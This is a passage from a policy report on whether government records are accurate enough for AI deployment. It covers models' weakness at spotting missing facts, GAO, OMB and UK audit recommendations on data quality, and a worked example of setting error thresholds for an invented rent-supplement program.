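If staff resolve only 70% of referred cases correctly, accuracy in the worked example falls from 88.4% to 85.4%, which is still 7 percentage points higher than the 78.4% without referrals.

Staff can also do better with an algorithm than without one. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment covering 4,681 reports of possible child neglect or abuse. For a random selection of families, the teams deciding whom to investigate could see a risk score based on child welfare records. The researchers concluded that combining people with the algorithm made the system more efficient, and the results suggest that disparities between children narrowed. The teams had the score in addition to their usual information, and they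 could draw on knowledge that was not in the records.

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, a careful reader could have found the error from the case itself. But a caseworker who checks an AI summary against the faulty record it was based on will find that the two agree. Those experiments therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would catch a mistake that comes from the record.

### Missing facts

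Even capable models are poor at detecting missing information. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each pairing a clean note with a flawed version. In 298 pairs, they removed a fact that was in the consultation transcript, and in the other 202 they added or altered one. A model with access to the transcript then scored the notes, using eight versions of the checking instructions. It ranked the clean note higher in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with missing facts, where guessing would score 50%.

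Earlier tests outside medicine found the same weakness. Omissions may be harder to detect than wrong statements because they leave no text for the model to check. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. One version found 25% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones, and another found 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

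This method needs a transcript or some other list of what the note should contain. An agency could write a list for each type of file, for instance requiring an entry for allergies or a date for every wage figure, and have the model check each file against it item by item. That would find blank fields, but not the absence of a fact that nobody thought to require.

Models sometimes mask missing data by filling in the blanks themselves. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), four recent models copied information from Indian outpatient prescriptions into set fields. When the information for a field was missing from the prescription, GPT-5.6 correctly left the field empty 93% of the time but supplied a value in 833 of about 11,200 cases. At that rate, an agency with a million blank fields would have about 74,000 invented entries. Claude Opus 5 filled in missing information most often of the four.

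Many serious faults in government records are omissions that leave no visible gap, such as a Universal Credit claimant's concealed partner, the weekly wages behind Michigan's quarterly totals, or a depot's file that never reaches the Pentagon's platform. Even a model that reads the remaining records perfectly cannot flag these omissions, because nothing in those records shows that anything is missing.

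This limits q, however good the model is. If only 30% of bad records contain a visible clue and the model catches 90% of those, q is 27%. In the example with 200 bad records, the model would refer 54 and miss 146. A model that caught every visible clue would still miss 140, so accuracy could not exceed 86% even if it made no other mistakes. The 30% is an assumption, and no experiment described here measured the real figure for an agency.

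Tests such as MEDEC don't measure this problem, because the people who planted the errors chose ones that a reader could recognize from the text and medical knowledge. GPT-5's 78.5% on those texts is therefore weak evidence of how many of an agency's bad records it would find. To estimate that, an agency would have to compare a random sample of its files with outside evidence, such as an employer's weekly payroll or a visit to the warehouse.

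## What auditors want in place before deployment

Auditors in the United States and Britain have published long lists of what an agency should check before it relies on an AI system. They largely agree on the checks, which include where the data came from, whether a sample of the data is correct and whether enough staff are free to review the results. They almost never say how good the results have to be, so an agency that follows every recommendation may still have to decide how many wrong records are too many.

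### GAO's eight data practices

The most detailed list is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a framework for agencies that build, buy or run AI and for the auditors who examine them. GAO based it on 34 interviews, a literature review and a forum of 23 experts. It contains 31 practices, each with questions for the agency and evidence for the auditor to collect. The practices are not legally binding.

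Eight of them concern data. The first five apply to the data that developers use to build and test a model:

1. Document where the data came from and how anyone has changed or labeled them since.
2. Assess whether the data are reliable and represent the people the system will serve.
3. Explain how the data are organized, and keep the training data separate from the test data.
4. Justify the choice of variables, especially sensitive ones such as demographic details.
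5. Assess any synthetic data, and any values that somebody filled in to replace missing ones.

The other three apply to the data that the system uses once it is running:

6. Check how the data streams depend on one another, and look for unexpected correlations between them.
7. Look for bias and gaps in all the data the system uses.
8. Assess security and privacy.

The second practice would have caught the central fault in Michigan. GAO considers data reliable only if they are accurate, complete and valid measures of the thing in question. Michigan's quarterly wage totals were not valid measures of weekly pay. GAO also tells auditors to review samples of the data and run their own statistics, so they don't have to trust the agency's assessment.

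The fifth practice covers Michigan's income spreading, a crude form of imputation (filling in missing values). An agency following the framework would have to explain why it chose that method, and an auditor would test whether it was valid. However, GAO lists this practice under data for building models, and MiDAS did not learn from data, so an agency that read the framework narrowly could skip the check for a fixed rule.

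GAO proposes checking for correlations between data streams, mainly to find bias. The same check could show that two databases agree only because one was copied from the other.

For the third practice, GAO draws on *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a 2020 paper by the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. If developers test a model on cases it learned from, the model will look more accurate than it will be in use. GAO also cites the paper when it recommends measuring a system's accuracy separately for each demographic group.

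### Governance, performance and monitoring

The framework's nine governance practices include setting clear goals for the system, naming who is responsible for it, planning for its risks and telling outsiders about its limits.

Under the nine performance practices, agencies should test each component and then the whole system, including on data unlike any it has processed before. Agencies must also decide how closely people should supervise the system. A person may make every decision, may watch the system and take over when something goes wrong, or may have no way to intervene. GAO recommends closer supervision where a mistake could affect someone's rights, and tells auditors to look at how much work the arrangement leaves for staff.

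One forum participant pointed out that current tests may not give enough confidence in a system. GAO suggests that in that case the agency could rely on the AI less, supervise it more closely or redesign it to make it easier to test. The framework gives no more direct guidance on what an agency should do with a system that isn't ready.

The five monitoring practices apply after launch. Data drift means that incoming data no longer resemble the training data, for example because many more claimants have several small jobs. Model drift means that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, so that a pattern that once suggested fraud now suggests an ordinary gig worker. GAO tells agencies to decide in advance what range of drift they will accept, and to consider retraining the model if drift goes beyond it. The range should depend on the risks, and GAO gives no figure. Agencies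 should also decide when to retire the system and under what conditions to use it more widely.

### Buying a model from somebody else

Agencies often buy AI, which makes some of these checks harder. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government. Officials at these agencies and at the Commerce Department all reported trouble working out how to test AI before and after signing a contract. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined universal tests exist because AI services vary so much.

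The contract can also limit testing. To save time, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool meant to help communities plan for disasters, and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. GSA received a chatbot it had not asked for when the vendor added one to its building maintenance software. Readiness checks depend on someone at the agency deciding to deploy AI, which may not happen if a supplier switches on a new feature.

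In another FEMA project, a model assessed disaster damage from aerial images. Staff found that it was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of the problems for colleagues. FEMA chose to keep using the vendor for another 12 months, but had retired the system by February 2026.

OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, encourages agencies to test products before awarding a contract. An agency that runs its own evaluation should use data that the vendor cannot see and that are as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. Similarity matters a great deal for agencies with poor records, because if staff clean the test files first, the model will perform better in the test than on the uncleaned files it has to work with.

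### Recommendations in Britain

British auditors have focused more on the systems and data that departments share. In its 2025 report on fraud analytics, the National Audit Office recommended that the government's digital service and its fraud authority keep track of the most important datasets and work with their owners to supply timely data in a consistent format. Official registers can be unreliable. Companies House, which registers British companies, traditionally did not verify what companies told it, and MPs found that errors and fake entries undermined its data. It gained powers to check and remove information in March 2024.

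The auditors also called for a managed process for sharing data, with standard templates and targets for approval times. Departments had run 28 fraud-related pilots under a 2017 data-sharing law. Thirteen supported one-off programs such as pandemic aid, so they would not normally continue. Of the other 15, three were still running in June 2025, four had become routine and eight had ended without doing so.

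Readiness also depends on staffing. The National Audit Office reported that staff shortages had delayed the detection of overpayments in transactions that software had flagged as risky, most notably in Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone. It recommended that departments keep adjusting both the tool and the number of reviewers. It also wanted departments to consider fraud checks when designing a new system, because early choices about how to collect and structure data determine what they can analyze later.

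In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee called on the government to fund repairs to the highest-risk legacy systems, measure what old systems cost, track the repair money and remove barriers to sharing good data. Its report drew on the National Audit Office's 2024 work on AI.

### What governments require of themselves

American rules depend mainly on how an agency uses AI. OMB's other April 2025 memo, M-25-21, sets rules for "high-impact" AI, which VA applied to its ambient scribe but not to its chat tools. The category also includes AI behind decisions that significantly affect people's civil rights. The rules that apply therefore depend heavily on how the agency classifies a system. Neither memo sets a maximum error rate.

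Britain relies more on disclosure. Departments must publish a record of algorithmic tools that affect decisions about the public. The National Audit Office found in 2025 that departments had not complied with this rule for most counter-fraud tools. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026), which contains the government's replies to the Public Accounts Committee, reports that the government had published more than 130 records by May 2026. Officials who approve large digital projects now check whether AI projects comply.

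The government is tightening its rules on data through a Data Asset Management Policy, which it is introducing over the 18 months from May 2026. The policy requires departments to identify their critical data, name an owner for it, and meet minimum requirements for quality and compatibility with other systems. In its reply, the government did not say what the minimums are.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets a legal standard for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include many that decide who can receive public benefits. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. These duties have not yet taken effect, and the article sets no numerical limits.

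The table lists the main criteria. Most of its measures are possible ways to test a criterion and do not come from the auditors.

| Criterion | Who proposes it | How an agency could measure it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known origin | GAO | Share of fields with a documented source | None |
| Data that measure the right thing | GAO, EU AI Act | Field-by-field comparison with the legal rule | None |
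| Accurate and complete data | GAO, EU AI Act | Random sample compared with outside evidence | None |
| Data that represent the people served | GAO, EU AI Act | Error rates for each group in the sample | None |
| Valid estimates for missing values | GAO | Estimates compared with known values | None |
| Realistic test data that the vendor has not seen | OMB | Test on uncleaned files the agency has held back | Yes or no |
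| Enough staff to review flags | National Audit Office, GAO | Flags per month compared with reviews per month | None |
| Limits on drift | GAO | Regular comparison with the original test | Agency sets its own |
| Money to repair risky old systems | Public Accounts Committee | Share of the highest-risk systems with funding | All of them, by implication |
| Public record of the tool | UK government | Whether the department has published one | Yes or no |

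### How an agency could set a threshold

Because data quality depends on the use, no single error limit would suit all of government, but an agency can work out a limit for each use. Suppose a model flags people whom it believes the agency is overpaying. Let *s* be the cost of having a caseworker check a flag, *h* the harm done by acting on a wrong flag, and *w* the share of flags that are wrong. Acting without a check saves *s* each time and does *w* × *h* of harm on average, so it is worthwhile only if

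*w* < *s* ÷ *h*.

If a check costs $45 and wrongly stopping someone's rent money does $600 of harm, skipping the check is justified only when no more than 7.5% of flags are wrong. If the action is only a form asking the person to confirm some details, a mistake might cost $10 of their time, so checking first would cost more than the mistake at any error rate. The harm is hard to put in dollars, and some people will object to doing so at all, but auditors and the public can challenge a figure that is written down.

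An agency can check its records against an error limit with a fairly small sample. If 59 randomly chosen files contain no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its files are wrong, because the chance of drawing 59 clean files at a 5% error rate is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. A limit of 1% requires 299 clean files, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. The agency needs a separate sample for each group it wants to judge.

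### An imaginary rent supplement

Suppose a state pays a monthly rent supplement to 100,000 households, with the amount based on each household's income and size. A vendor offers a model that predicts which households the state is overpaying, and suggests letting the model stop their payments automatically. All figures in this example are invented.

1. **Purpose and origin.** Income comes from employers' monthly reports, which suit a monthly benefit. Household size comes from the application form, which may be years old, so it does not show who lives there now. The address file turns out to be a copy of the addresses in the employers' reports, so a match between the two proves nothing.
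2. **Accuracy.** Staff contact a random sample of 500 households and their employers. The recorded income is right for 485 households, but the household size is right for only 425, an error rate of 15%.
3. **Groups.** Of the 500 households, 100 moved in the past year. The household size is wrong for 40 of these and for 35 of the other 400, or about 9%. People who move would bear much more of the risk.
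4. **Hidden test.** The agency tests the model on 5,000 randomly chosen households that staff have already checked in full. It leaves the errors in the files. The agency had overpaid 250 of these households. The model flags 150 of them, plus 250 households that were paid correctly, so 37.5% of its flags are right.
5. **Test on corrected files.** Staff put the right household sizes into the 5,000 files and run the model again. It flags the same 150 overpaid households but only 100 of the others, so 60% of its flags are right. One outdated field caused more than half of the false flags.
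6. **Staff.** For all 100,000 households, the model would produce 8,000 flags a year with the old files and 5,000 with the corrected ones. The agency's free caseworkers can review 6,000, so they could keep up only with the corrected files.
7. **Monitoring.** The agency decides before launch that it will pause the model if fewer than half of the flags in any quarter are right.

The agency should not let the model stop payments. Even with corrected files, 40% of the flags would be wrong, far above the 7.5% limit, and about 2,000 households a year would wrongly lose their rent money. A much better model might meet the limit, but people would still need notice and a chance to reply, which Michigan did not give them.

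Limited use of the model is reasonable. The agency could ask every household to confirm its size, then let the model refer cases to caseworkers while payments continue. Some households won't answer, so the agency should repeat the hidden test once the forms come back. Until then, it could use the model to choose which households get the form first, since a mistake there would do little harm.

The agency could get this result even with a good model. The main obstacle is one field in the records, which the agency could not have found by reading the vendor's test scores.

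### Accepted and carried out

Agencies usually agree with auditors, so their acceptance of a recommendation is little help in predicting what they will do next. By May 2026, the British government had accepted 569 of the 613 recommendations (93%) that the Public Accounts Committee had made in that session of Parliament.

In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the government accepted all of the committee's recommendations on AI and gave target dates. Emran Mian, the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, later revised several of the dates, citing limited resources and a reorganization. Beyond the Vote, a website that tracks parliamentary documents, summarizes his letter in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

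| Recommendation | Original date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cost of legacy systems | January 2026 | Moved to autumn 2026 |
| Track the money for repairs | January 2026 | Moved to autumn 2026 |
| Publish a framework for buying AI | January 2026 | Moved to September 2026 |
| Explain how reforms will close the digital skills gap | March 2026 | Completed in May 2026 |
| Consider placing digital specialists in senior posts | June 2026 | Moved to December 2026 |
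| Collect lessons from AI purchases (four US agencies) | Set by each agency | All four open in July 2026 |

The last row refers to GAO's four recommendations of April 2026, which all four agencies accepted. The agencies had until the end of December 2025 to update their AI policies to comply with OMB's memo, but as of September 2025 none of those policies required staff to record such lessons. Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. An open recommendation may mean only that GAO has not yet confirmed the change.

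The British government has made some progress on protecting money meant for repairing old systems. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported that the Treasury and the Government Digital Service were watching departments' spending and would step in if that money went elsewhere. Departments are also due to report on it every six months from 2026.

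The UK government still doesn't know which systems to repair first. In May 2026 it told MPs that it could not rank legacy systems across government with the data it had collected in 2024, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The data were incomplete and out of date, and left out the health service, the police and local councils. The scores for how bad each system was also matched poorly with the inefficiency it caused. The data thus had the same faults as many of the records in those systems, and would fail GAO's test of whether data measure the right thing. The department is trying other approaches, including regular reviews of departments' performance and pilots of AI tools that repair old code.

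VA accepted its inspector general's recommendations on chat tools, at least in principle, while the Pentagon rejected the recommendations that would have made Advana's managers responsible for checking incoming data. Departments seem more willing to promise a plan or policy than to take on a continuing duty to check records, though these cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

### Waiting for clean data

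If agencies had to clean all their records first, many would never deploy AI. DWP, for example, would have to wait at least until its modernization program ends in 2032–33, and new errors would enter its records in the meantime. Delay also has drawbacks. The National Audit Office estimates that fraud and error cost British taxpayers between £55 billion and £81 billion in 2023–24. The government's digital service believes that data analytics could save up to £6 billion a year, although that estimate excludes the cost of achieving the savings. VA officials told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new.

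The National Audit Office's 2019 report called perfect data impossible and very costly and said that data should be "good enough", according to ITPro's *UK government's poor data practices unpicked in NAO report*. GAO likewise wants data that are appropriate for the intended purpose. An agency can therefore judge readiness separately for each use. In the rent example, outdated household sizes rule out automatic stops but don't prevent the agency from using the model to decide who gets a form. The agency has to fix only one field before caseworkers can use the model, and can leave the rest of its records for later.

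A weakness of judging each use separately is that uses change, as they did when VA clinicians began drafting medical notes with general-purpose chat tools. The National Audit Office warned that pilots may not include the more complicated cases that arise when a department expands a tool. GAO's practice of setting conditions before expansion addresses this only if somebody notices that the use has changed. An agency that lets a model rank cases would need to repeat the assessment before letting it decide them, and a log of what staff do with the output would help the agency know when a new assessment is due.

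Agencies also have a reason to classify a use as low-risk, because that exempts them from the tests. An outside check on the classification would make the approach more trustworthy, and inspectors general already have the access needed to do it.

The time checking takes is a weaker reason to skip it. A small team can telephone 59 or even 299 households in days or weeks. Delays of years come from getting data an agency does not hold. British officials told the auditors that data-sharing agreements can take months or even years to negotiate, against an indicative timeline of about 20 weeks that nobody formally monitors. While it waits, the agency can run the model on lower-stakes work with the records it has, as long as it has measured how inaccurate they are.
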